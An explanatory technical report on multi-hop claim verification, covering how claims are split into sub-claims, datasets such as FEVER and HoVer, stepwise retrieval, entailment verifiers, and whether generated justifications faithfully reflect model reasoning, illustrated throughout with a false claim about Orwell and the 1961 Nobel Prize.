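# Multi-hop claim verification by splitting claims into sub-claims, and whether the explanations are faithful

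## What multi-hop claim verification is

Claim verification means deciding whether a statement is true by comparing it with written evidence. A system either receives the relevant evidence along with the claim or searches for it in a collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web. It then returns a verdict, a label such as "supported" or "refuted". Some systems add a justification, a text explaining the verdict to the reader.

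A multi-hop claim is one that a checker can assess only by combining two or more facts, usually from different documents. For example, the claim "The author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year the Berlin Wall was built" has three parts. It is true that George Orwell wrote the novel and that East Germany began building the Wall in 1961. But Orwell did not win the prize that year, so the whole claim is false.

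Neither "Orwell" nor "1961" appears in the sentence. Each is a bridge entity, meaning a person, thing or date that the claim describes without naming and that the checker must identify before looking up the next fact. The term is also used in question answering. In *HotpotQA* (2018), a dataset of questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia passage, 42% of the sampled questions need a chain of this kind. Bridge entities are also why checkers often search for evidence in steps. *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the task so that the query for each new piece of evidence uses the claim together with the pieces already found.

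Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HoVer*, count hops by the number of supporting documents. By that count the Orwell claim has three hops, with one document each for the novel, the Wall and the 1961 prize. A system may not need all the documents, though. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined HotpotQA's bridge questions and found that only 27% required more than one hop. In another 35%, the irrelevant paragraphs supplied with the question offered so few plausible alternatives that a solver could mostly find the answer by its type alone. Similarly, a system can reject the Orwell claim by identifying Orwell and checking a list of literature laureates, without finding out when the Wall went up.

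### Labels, and three ways to refute one claim

The most common set of labels is "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The choice between the last two depends on how much the checker may assume. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, the first large dataset for this task, advised annotators not to label "Shakira is Canadian" as refuted merely because a sentence calls her a Colombian singer, since people can hold two citizenships.

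Longer claims make it harder to distinguish "refuted" from "not enough information". Jiang and colleagues give the example of a claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, paired with a sentence saying that a 2010 film had an English director. The sentence doesn't refute the claim, because Bale could have made another film that year. When they checked 100 of their claims, an additional annotator's label matched the majority label only 63% of the time. Agreement rose to 90% when they merged the two labels into "not supported".

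For the Orwell claim "refuted" is safe, and a checker can reach it on three separate grounds:

- **Orwell never won the prize.** This ground needs the author's name and a complete list of laureates. The date of the Wall is irrelevant to it.
- **Orwell died on 21 January 1950.** This sounds conclusive and, alone, isn't. According to the Nobel organisation's *Facts on the Nobel Prize in Literature*, the statutes have barred posthumous awards only since 1974. Erik Axel Karlfeldt received the literature prize posthumously in 1931, and Dag Hammarskjöld the Peace Prize in 1961, the very year in question. DW's *Nobel Prize records* supplies the missing premise: nobody could nominate a dead person, and both men died between nomination and announcement. Orwell had been dead for eleven years.
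- **The 1961 prize went to Ivo Andrić.** The official page, *Nobel Prize in Literature 1961*, gives Andrić's share as 1/1. The share matters for the same reason as Bale's other possible film. Two writers have split the literature prize on four occasions, and in a year like that the name of one winner would not rule out a second.

Most readers would accept a justification that cited any of these. A model could therefore reject the claim for one reason and cite another, and readers couldn't tell from the text.

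### One judgement or several

A direct classifier takes the whole claim with its evidence and returns only a label. This can be written as ŷ = M(*c*, *E*), where *c* is the claim, *E* the evidence, M the model and ŷ the label. A system may first search for the evidence. The 2018 baseline of Thorne and colleagues retrieved Wikipedia pages by word overlap, selected sentences from them, and passed these to a classifier that judged the whole claim at once. Its best version labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when a "supported" or "refuted" label counted only if the system had also returned the correct evidence. So for roughly one claim in five, the system gave the right label without returning the correct evidence.

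The alternative is a pipeline that splits the claim, checks the pieces and combines the results. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, set it out formally. Decomposition turns the claim *C* into sub-claims *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ, smaller statements that a system can check separately. (Some systems use questions instead.) Each sub-claim *s*ⱼ has its own evidence *E*ⱼ and receives its own label *y*ⱼ from a verifier, the model that judges whether evidence supports a statement. The verdict is then

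*Y* = *f*(*C*, {(*s*ⱼ, *E*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ)}),

where *f* is the aggregation rule. It can be a fixed rule, such as "refute the claim if any sub-claim is refuted", or another model. For the Orwell claim the pipeline might ask who wrote the novel (Orwell), when construction of the Wall began (1961), and whether Orwell won the literature prize in 1961 (no). The record of these steps, with the evidence and the verdict, is the trace.

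A trace lets a reader see which part of a claim failed, while a direct classifier returns only a label such as "refuted". Akhter and colleagues acknowledge this gain in transparency but warn that a bad split or a wrong sub-claim label can mislead the final step. If a verifier labels each of three sub-claims correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time.

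When a claim is false, a pipeline can make a mistake and still reach the right verdict more often than that arithmetic suggests. A pipeline that misdated the Wall to 1962 would then find that Orwell did not win in 1962 either, and would still answer "refuted". *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for right answers that a model reaches through invalid intermediate steps. *SAFE* is about multi-hop question answering, but the Orwell claim shows how easily the same thing could happen in verification, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the steps before it were correct.

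### Plausible, grounded and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Fact-checking needs a third term because its justifications also make statements about the world. A justification is grounded if the evidence supports those statements. Not all papers use the terms this way. *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "faithfulness" to mean that an answer rests on the supplied evidence, which this report calls groundedness.

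Suppose a model rejects the Orwell claim because it learned in training that Orwell never won a Nobel Prize, but justifies the verdict by writing that the 1961 prize went to Ivo Andrić. The justification is plausible and the evidence supports it, but it is unfaithful. It is a post-hoc rationalisation, written to fit a verdict the model had reached for another reason. A model might also reach the right verdict with a justification that is faithful but ungrounded. For example, it might reject the claim because it wrongly believes Winston Churchill won the 1961 prize (he won in 1953), and give that as its reason.

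A reader who sees the sentence about Andrić will assume that the system checks dates. Suppose the claim named *And Quiet Flows the Don* instead. Its author, Mikhail Sholokhov, did win the literature prize, but in 1965. A model that only checks whether the author ever won would wrongly accept the new claim, and the reader could not have predicted that error from the earlier justification.

Giving a model evidence does not show whether it answered from that evidence or from memory. Zhao and colleagues compare a model's answers with and without the evidence. They argue that if the two answers agree, the model may have answered from memory both times.

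Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation describes the model's real reasoning. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model reasoned would need no explanation. Showing that explanations improve users' decisions does not establish faithfulness either. Their counterexample is an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the more plausible highlights accompany correct answers, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

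A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), even calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. Sun's Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still uses the distinction and treats utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a separate quality.

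Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that every method will fail on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. Researchers have since devised tests that change the input or the explanation and check whether the verdict changes.

### The datasets

Three of the main datasets use claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. For FEVER, annotators turned sentences from about 50,000 popular pages into short claims, then paraphrased them, negated them, made substitutions, or made them more general or more specific. Other annotators labelled the claims without seeing the source sentence. Only 12.15% of the claims need evidence from more than one page, so FEVER is mostly single-hop.

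Jiang and colleagues built HoVer to be harder. Annotators rewrote HotpotQA's questions and answers as two-hop claims, then lengthened some of them by replacing a name with a description from another article. For example, "Patrick Carpentier", a racing driver, became "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". Each replacement adds a hop, up to four. People rarely phrase claims this way, but the phrasing forces a system to identify bridge entities. Some shortcuts remain. A classifier based on BERT, a small language model by present standards, labelled 63.7% of HoVer claims correctly without any evidence, where guessing would give 50%.

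*EX-FEVER* (2023) contains two- and three-hop claims from hyperlinked articles, each with a human-written explanation. For a supported claim, the explanation has one sentence per document. For a refuted claim, it also identifies the part that the documents contradict. For example, one altered claim gives the release date of Queen's 1975 album as 21 December instead of 21 November, and the explanation corrects the date.

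*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares sentences written by Wikipedia's editors with the web pages they cite. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into sub-claims, three on average, and people labelled those. A claim counts as supported only if all its sub-claims are. In the development set, 55.8% of sub-claims are supported, but only 33.0% of claims are. The claims combine several facts, but they weren't deliberately built as chains, as HoVer's were.

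The other two datasets use claims that people made in public and journalists then checked. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) introduces ClaimDecomp, a dataset of complex political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Annotators reconstructed the yes/no questions behind the journalists' reasoning. Some of these questions cover points the claim doesn't state. In one example, Joe Biden cited statistics that were correct but came from different periods. Checking only the stated parts would have passed the claim, but the comparison was misleading, and PolitiFact rated the claim "half-true".

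In *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) recorded the evidence for each claim as questions and answers from the web, restricted as far as possible to pages older than the claim. A new annotator then had to reach the same verdict from those answers alone, and they dropped the claim if a second round also ended in disagreement. The written justifications may go a step beyond the evidence. For example, if the evidence shows that 33% of a group had been vaccinated by 31 January, a justification may include the inference that 50% by 1 February is unlikely. The argument from Orwell's death needs a similar extra step.

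| Dataset | Claims | Where the claims come from | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (2018) | 185,445 | Written from Wikipedia | Supported, refuted, not enough information |
| HoVer (2020) | 26,171 | Written from Wikipedia, two to four hops | Supported, not supported |
| EX-FEVER (2023) | About 61,000 | Written from Wikipedia, two or three hops | Supported, refuted, not enough information |
| WiCE (2023) | 1,967, with 5,377 sub-claims | Existing Wikipedia sentences | Supported, partially supported, not supported |
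| ClaimDecomp (2022) | 1,200, with 6,555 sub-questions | Political claims checked by PolitiFact | Six, from "pants on fire" to "true" |
| AVeriTeC (2023) | 4,568 | Public claims checked by 50 organisations | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking |

Akhter and colleagues note that most datasets in the field come from Wikipedia, and that language models handle simple Wikipedia claims better than real-world ones. Good scores on HoVer or EX-FEVER may not carry over to political claims.

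Real claims also create a scoring problem, because journalists mostly check false or misleading ones. In AVeriTeC's development set, 61.0% of the claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be 61.0% accurate. That is higher than the 53.2% that *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports for GPT-4o without evidence. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the four classes, would be 25%.

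## How a claim is split into sub-claims

Researchers have written sub-claims as plain statements, yes/no questions, steps of a small program and logical predicates. Splitting text into single facts is an older idea, but the systems that best illustrate these forms date from 2022 and 2023. Those systems ran on models that are now obsolete, but later systems still build on their methods. The choice of form matters most for multi-hop claims, because their sub-claims depend on one another.

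### Statements and questions

The simplest split is a list of short statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information, much like the units that Nenkova and Passonneau had used for summaries in 2004. Min and colleagues were scoring biographies written by language models, and whole sentences were too coarse a unit for that. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and about 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. In their study InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, proposed a split, people revised it, and other people compared each fact with Wikipedia. For a text *y* with atomic facts *A*ᵧ and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

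*f*(*y*) = (number of facts in *A*ᵧ that *C* supports) / |*A*ᵧ|.

The formula rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is never debatable, every fact matters equally, and the source's statements don't conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same steps and assumptions.

Atomic facts for the Orwell claim might be:

- *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has an author.
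- The author won the Nobel Prize in Literature.
- The Berlin Wall went up in a particular year.
- The author won the prize in that year.

Two of the four statements are true, so the score is 50%. That would be a fair score for a biography, but the Orwell claim is simply false. The last statement also makes no sense alone. A splitter could write "George Orwell won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1961" instead, but it would be supplying the name and date from memory before looking at any evidence, and if it guessed the wrong name, the later steps would check the wrong person.

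Chen and colleagues sorted a sample of ClaimDecomp's yes/no questions into two kinds. Literal questions can be written from the claim's wording alone, while implied questions require outside knowledge to write. The political claims had about two literal questions and one implied question each. For the Orwell claim, the literal questions would be "Did the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* win the Nobel Prize in Literature?" and "Did he win it in the year the Berlin Wall went up?" An implied question would be "Was he still alive that year?", which someone would think to ask only if they knew that the prize doesn't go to people long dead.

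Questions like that one, which require domain knowledge, made up 38.8% of the implied questions. Another 37.6% required background on the claim, 16.5% were about what the speaker was hinting at, and 7.1% checked the use of statistics. For example, when a claim said that no other country has as many gun deaths as the United States, an annotator asked whether the country also has the highest percentage.

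Chen and colleagues then trained T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write the questions. It recovered 74% of the annotators' literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When they also gave it the professional fact-checker's justification, the figures rose to 95% and 50%. The test was small, with 146 questions from 50 claims, and one of the researchers judged the matches. A system checking a new claim has no such justification. Chen and colleagues concluded that splitting and searching can't run strictly one after the other, because writing good questions requires reading something relevant first.

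### Programs and predicates

A list of questions leaves open how the answers fit together. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, made this explicit with ProgramFC, a system that turns each claim into a short program. They showed Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, 20 claims with matching programs and had it write a program for each new claim. The program can call three functions. `Question` returns an answer, `Verify` returns true or false for a simple statement, and `Predict` combines the results with "and", "or" and "not". In this format, the Orwell claim becomes:

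```
def program():
    answer_1 = Question("Who is the author of Nineteen Eighty-Four?")
    answer_2 = Question("In which year did construction of the Berlin Wall begin?")
    fact_1 = Verify("{answer_1} won the Nobel Prize in Literature in {answer_2}.")
    label = Predict(fact_1)
```

Each line names a function, gives it an argument and stores the result in a variable. An interpreter runs the lines in order and, before calling `Verify`, replaces `{answer_1}` with "George Orwell" and `{answer_2}` with "1961", so Codex can write out the whole check without naming either bridge entity. FLAN-T5, a separate model, handles the `Question` and `Verify` calls.

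A program can run without errors and still check the wrong thing. One HoVer claim placed a ghost town called Emery near a city that lies close to the Ohio Turnpike. Codex's program looked up a city near Emery and then checked whether that city, rather than Emery itself, was near the one by the Turnpike. In Pan and colleagues' sample of failures on four-hop claims, 77% came from faulty programs.

Codex also had trouble when a claim's wording gave no hint of the steps needed to check it. Pan and colleagues give the example "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop". To check this, a program has to find when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, but the claim mentions neither date. HoVer hardly tests the ability to infer such steps, because most of its claims state them explicitly.

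Wang and Shu (2023), in *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used logical notation instead. Their system, FOLK, had GPT-3.5 rewrite a claim as predicates, each naming a relation and the things it connects. Each predicate comes with an instruction in plain English and, in most of their examples, its own follow-up question. For the Orwell claim, these could be:

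```
Write(the author, Nineteen Eighty-Four) ::: Verify who wrote Nineteen Eighty-Four
Begin(construction of the Berlin Wall, the year) ::: Verify the year in which construction of the Berlin Wall began
Win(the author, the Nobel Prize in Literature, the year) ::: Verify that the author won the Nobel Prize in Literature in that year

Followup Question: Who wrote Nineteen Eighty-Four?
Followup Question: In which year did construction of the Berlin Wall begin?
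Followup Question: Did the author of Nineteen Eighty-Four win the Nobel Prize in Literature in that year?
```

FOLK joins the predicates with "and", so the claim is supported if all of them are true and refuted if any is false. It uses the top Google result for each question as the answer. GPT-3.5 then fills in the names and labels each predicate true or false. In this example, it labels `Win(George Orwell, the Nobel Prize in Literature, 1961)` false.

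The repeated phrases "the author" and "the year" hold the claim together. Standard first-order logic would write it as

∃*x* ∃*y* [Write(*x*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four*) ∧ Begin(Wall, *y*) ∧ Win(*x*, Nobel, *y*)],

meaning that there is one person *x* and one year *y* for which all three parts are true. Suppose a system checked the parts separately, each time accepting any person and any year. Someone did write the novel, the Wall did go up in some year, and Ivo Andrić did win the prize in 1961. Every part would pass, and so would the false claim. ProgramFC prevents this by carrying one stored answer from line to line. FOLK's notation has no such device, so it relies on GPT-3.5 to treat "the author" as the same person throughout.

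The predicates still seem to help with the verdict. Wang and Shu gave GPT-3.5 the same search answers but replaced the predicates with a chain-of-thought prompt. On HoVer's three-hop claims, the chain-of-thought prompt had a macro F1 (which counts each label equally) of 41.2, compared with 54.8 for FOLK. They sampled only 100 claims per dataset, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Later systems reuse both notations. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025) keeps FOLK's predicates and adds a filter that removes sub-claims no evidence could settle. *CECOR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ProgramFC's programs to produce training data. It takes the program for a true claim, puts an error into one step, turns the result back into a sentence and trains a model to correct it. Other researchers now train the splitter with reinforcement learning.

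### Splitting at once or step by step

FOLK writes all its questions before it searches, so its question about the prize goes to Google with "the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*" in place of the name and "that year" in place of the year. The query lacks "Orwell" and "1961", the words most likely to appear in a useful document, because they are the answers to the other two questions. Those two can be answered in either order or at the same time, but the question about the prize needs both answers first.

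ProgramFC plans its steps before it runs and fills in their wording as it goes. Pan and colleagues found that on HoVer's four-hop claims, searching step by step raised recall (the share of the needed paragraphs that appear in the top ten results) by 37.1% compared with a single search using the whole claim. They attribute the gain to names that are found only during the check, such as Christopher Nolan's in a claim about "the director of the film *Interstellar*".

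*QACHECK* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is a demonstration system that checks a claim by asking a series of questions, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers rather than following a fixed plan. It has separate modules for generating questions, answering them and checking the question-answer pairs, and it shows the user the source behind each answer.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact in Fragments*, extended the idea in a system called Atomic Fact Extraction and Verification (AFEV), built on GPT-3.5. They write each step as

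*F*ₜ = Extractor(*C*, *F*₁…ₜ₋₁, *y*₁…ₜ₋₁, *r*₁…ₜ₋₁),

where *C* is the claim, *F*ₜ the next fact to check, and *F*, *y* and *r* the earlier facts, their labels and a one-sentence rationale for each. The rationale can pass a bridge entity along. In their example, the claim says that the Ciutat Esportiva Joan Gamper is the training ground of a Catalan football club, and that an ambassador of "that football club" won the Ballon d'Or. Checking the part about the training ground produces a rationale that names FC Barcelona. The next fact then concerns an ambassador of FC Barcelona, its rationale identifies Lionel Messi, and the fact after that is about Messi.

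AFEV can change direction during a check, which a fixed program cannot do. If a rationale mentioned that Orwell died in 1950, AFEV could next check for posthumous awards. But it is just as vulnerable to an early mistake. If the first rationale named Aldous Huxley, the rest of the check would be about Huxley. AFEV also stops only when the facts cover the whole claim, so it would still look up the Wall's date after finding that Orwell never won the prize.

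Extracting facts one at a time improved accuracy only slightly. On HoVer's 4,000 test claims, AFEV labelled 78.87% correctly. When it had to produce all its facts at once, accuracy was 1.2 to 1.8 points lower, at 77.66% in one of the paper's tables and 77.04% in another. Hiding the earlier rationales from the extractor lowered accuracy by only 0.13 points, or about five claims, and slightly raised macro F1. That is surprising if the rationales mainly serve to supply names. GPT-3.5 may have been able to name many of these well-documented people and clubs from its training data.

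### What makes a good split

Four requirements recur in this work, and they are hard to satisfy all at once. Each sub-claim should state one thing (atomicity), be something evidence can settle (verifiability), and make sense on its own (decontextualisation). Together, the sub-claims should include everything the verdict depends on (coverage).

"The author won the prize in that year" is atomic, but nobody can check it on its own. If a splitter replaces "the author" and "that year" with the descriptions they stand for, it reproduces the original claim. "George Orwell won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1961" is short and clear, but the splitter can safely write it only after the other questions are answered. Decontextualising a multi-hop claim therefore partly requires finding evidence, which careful rewording at the start cannot replace.

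Once the name is known, the next decision is how much context to add to the sub-claim. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) argues that fully atomic facts are the wrong unit and proposes "molecular" facts, which stand alone while adding as little information as possible. For the sentence "He died in 1950", "George Orwell died in 1950" is probably enough. "George Orwell, the former BBC producer who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, died in 1950" removes any doubt about which Orwell is meant, but it gives the verifier two more facts to check, and a mistake in either could make it reject a correct date.

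Some systems keep the context outside the sub-claim. Chen and colleagues don't require their questions to stand alone, since whoever answers them can also read the claim, with its speaker and date. AFEV likewise gives its verifier the original claim alongside each fact. This avoids rewriting each sub-claim to stand alone, but the verifier could judge the whole claim instead of the one part, and the labels in the trace would then no longer be independent.

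Splitting a claim can also lose part of its meaning. In one example in FOLK's prompt, Wang and Shu split the claim that a sumo wrestler "committed match-fixing, ending his career in 2011 that started in 1989". Their predicates cover his occupation, the match-fixing and the end of his career, but leave out 1989. Trinh and colleagues add a predicate for the starting date when they use the same claim. Neither version checks whether the match-fixing *ended* his career. If he had fixed matches and then retired because of an injury, every predicate would be true but the claim would be false.

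Filtering for verifiability can reduce coverage too. Trinh and colleagues' filter drops sub-claims that are subjective, emotional or anecdotal. Dropping an opinion does little harm when it is incidental, as when a claim about Orwell's prizes also calls him a genius. But in a political claim the opinion may be the main point, with an accurate statistic added to make it persuasive. The filter would leave only the statistic, and the system could then return "supported" for the whole claim.

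A claim has no single correct split. Chen and colleagues wanted sets of questions that were comprehensive and concise, but when two of their annotators split the same claim, on average 18.4% of the questions had no equivalent in the other annotator's set.

### Hidden presuppositions

A question can also take for granted something that nobody has checked. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) uses the claim "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". Splitting it might produce the question "Which Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928?", which presupposes that one did and that there was an Oscar to win that year, although the first Oscars were in 1929.

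The Orwell claim can lead to the same mistake. A program could include the question "In which year did George Orwell win the Nobel Prize in Literature?" and compare the answer with 1961. The question has no true answer, but a question-answering model may return a year anyway, and if it returned 1961, the claim would pass. Min and colleagues found a related problem in biographies, where some facts depended on earlier, unsupported ones. Their annotators marked the dependent facts "irrelevant".

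Roy Dipta and Ferraro's method has three steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into questions. Its prompt adapts examples from WiCE, the dataset of Wikipedia sentences, by turning statements into questions.
2. The model rewrites each question to remove its presuppositions. The question about Bollywood becomes "Was there an Oscar in 1928?", then "If there was, has any Bollywood movie won it?", and then "If any did, which one?"
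3. A reasoning model reads the claim, the evidence and the questions, and returns a verdict.

The "if" wording lets the method write dependent questions in advance and makes the order of the checks clear, but it can't supply a missing name.

They tested the method on WiCE and on BioNLI, a set of biomedical claims, using three prompts. Two of these, SG1 and SG2, have nearly the same text but put the sections in a different order. The table gives balanced accuracy for QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

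| Dataset and prompt | No questions | Ordinary questions | Presupposition-free questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI, SG1 | 72.3 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| BioNLI, SG2 | 73.7 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| BioNLI, MiniCheck | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| WiCE, SG1 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| WiCE, SG2 | 76.4 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.7 | 81.7 | 82.3 |

Most of the gain comes from asking questions. Removing the presuppositions from those questions then adds 0.4 points on average on BioNLI and subtracts 0.5 on WiCE. These results don't support Roy Dipta and Ferraro's claim that removing presuppositions helps consistently.

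They also present presupposition-free questions as a way to make results depend less on the wording of the prompt, but ordinary questions reduce this dependence more. On WiCE, the gap between the best and worst prompts is 7.3 points without questions, 5.8 with presupposition-free questions and 3.5 with ordinary ones.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. On a sample of 300 BioNLI claims, removing presuppositions raised its balanced accuracy by 1.3 to 3.5 points, depending on the prompt. Some of this gain may be chance, since a single score on so few claims has a standard error of about 2.4 points. On WiCE, the effect for o4-mini was again close to zero. On FEVER, whose claims average eight words, the two Qwen models tested scored between 95.0% and 95.6% with or without questions.

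The method has not been tested on long chains, since neither WiCE nor BioNLI is built around bridge entities. Roy Dipta and Ferraro also did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions. Using another language model as the judge, they found that the ordinary questions covered 87% to 89% of WiCE's sub-claims.

Splitting a claim into too many questions can cause errors, as one of their failures shows. The claim was about hormone levels in patients with a disease abbreviated as DM, and its correct label was "supported". The splitter wrote five questions, and the rewriting step turned them into twenty, including "Does DM exist?" The reasoning model skipped about half of the twenty and returned the wrong verdict.

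## How evidence is found and each sub-claim is judged

A sub-claim such as "George Orwell won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1961" is useful only if the system can find a text that confirms or refutes it and then read that text correctly. Either step can fail, and a wrong verdict doesn't show which one did.

### From one passage to the next

A retrieval system cuts documents into passages and ranks the passages by how well they match a query. Keyword search ranks a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval turns the query and each passage into vectors and ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's, so it can match different words with similar meanings. Many systems merge the two rankings.

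Both methods struggle to find a passage about something the query doesn't name. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, illustrate this with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes three passages, which state that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The last one shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search for the whole claim may rank it no higher than a passage about any other French city. Searching in steps gets around this:

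1. The query "Who founded Acme?" finds the first passage, which names the bridge entity, Mira.
2. The query "Where was Mira born?" finds the second passage, which names another bridge entity, Alder.
3. The query "Which country is Alder in?" finds the third passage.

One of the tested search methods requires the model to support each answer with a quotation, and a program checks the quotation against the source before the answer goes into the next query. This makes it harder for the model to supply a name from memory.

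Other systems write no questions and instead add what they have already found to the query. In *Reasoning Paths as Signals*, Zheng and colleagues choose the passage for step *t* as

*e*ₜ = argmax over *s* ∈ *D* of sim(*q*ₜ, *s*),

where *D* is the collection, sim measures similarity, and *q*ₜ is a query built from the claim and the earlier passages *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ₋₁. Once a passage about *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is part of the query, the next search can match the name "Orwell".

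A wrong first passage would send such a search off course. CARP, a system that Lo, Shalin and colleagues, in *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning*, published in 2026, reduces this risk by following three chains of passages at once. At each hop it retrieves ten candidates for each chain, scores all the extended chains and keeps the best three, for up to four hops. With their settings, a chain's score is

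log *p*(*P*) = −(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₕ),

where *dⱼ* is the distance between the *j*-th passage and the query that found it. If a page about a film adaptation came first for the Orwell claim, the page about the novel could still survive in second or third place.

Stepwise search helps more as the number of hops grows. Lo and colleagues replaced it with a single search that returned four documents, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. Macro F1 on HoVer fell by 2.07 points for two-hop claims and 4.53 points for four-hop claims. In Zheng and colleagues' trained system, the same kind of change lowered accuracy by only 0.69 and 1.00 points.

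Even with good search, a system scores lower than it does with gold evidence, the passages that the dataset's annotators marked as necessary. With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CARP scored 78.3 on two-hop claims when it received gold evidence and 74.9 when it had to search. On four-hop claims, the scores were 73.3 and 65.4.

Extra searching can also reduce accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 9B on 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. They first used tiny collections that contained little besides the annotators' evidence. Of the 228 claims that had such evidence, one search found everything necessary for 226. The method that chains questions together was 14 to 23 points less accurate than a single search. It used eight to ten model calls per claim instead of about one, and failed to finish on 58 claims.

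They then switched to full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy with the single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the more elaborate methods they ran on these collections made up the loss. But they left out the question-chaining method, and FEVER's claims are mostly single-hop, so this is a weak test of searching in steps.

The verifier in this study could read at most eight passages, so it might not read every passage the system found. After each search, the system chose these passages again by comparing them with the original claim. A new passage could therefore replace an earlier one that was still needed for the chain.

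### How a verifier scores entailment

A verifier takes the evidence *E* and a sub-claim *s* and decides whether *E* entails *s*, meaning that someone who accepts *E* should accept *s* too. A classifier trained for this computes a number *z* for each of three labels and converts the numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

P(*y* | *E*, *s*) = exp(*z*ᵧ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵧ′),

where *y* is entailment, contradiction or neutral, and the sum runs over all three. These correspond to "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Suppose the sub-claim is "Construction of the Berlin Wall began in 1961". A passage that gives the date as August 1961 entails it, a passage that says 1962 contradicts it, and a passage about the fall of the Wall in 1989 is neutral. A large language model can do the same job from a prompt, usually by writing out the label.

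If the system starts with a question, it first has to turn it into a statement. Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, rewrites "Who directed Inception?" as "a person directed Inception". Statements about the passage itself, such as "this text contains information about who directed Inception", work badly because the classifier was trained on pairs of statements about the world.

### Why passages fail one at a time

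Search results include irrelevant passages, so many systems score each passage separately and drop those with low scores. On a multi-hop claim, this can discard evidence the system needs. A passage saying that construction of the Wall began in 1961 neither supports nor refutes the whole Orwell claim. Nor does a passage saying that Ivo Andrić won the 1961 prize, since it mentions neither the novel nor the Wall. A filter that compares each passage with the whole claim could drop both.

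Kumar measured this problem on questions rather than claims. One question asks what government job was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The paragraph about the film identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the paragraph about Temple contains the answer. But the question never names Temple, so her paragraph looks less relevant than the one about the film.

AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a necessary paragraph higher than an irrelevant one; guessing gives 0.5. A classifier with 184 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.927 on SQuAD, a set of single-hop questions. On three multi-hop sets, it reached only 0.643 (HotpotQA), 0.560 (MuSiQue) and 0.523 (2WikiMultihopQA).

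The classifier's entailment probability is much higher when it is given the necessary paragraphs together. On 200 HotpotQA questions, with the correct answer written into the statement, the average was 0.540 for the two necessary paragraphs and 0.127 for one necessary paragraph plus an irrelevant one. The pairs with an irrelevant paragraph were longer on average, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference.

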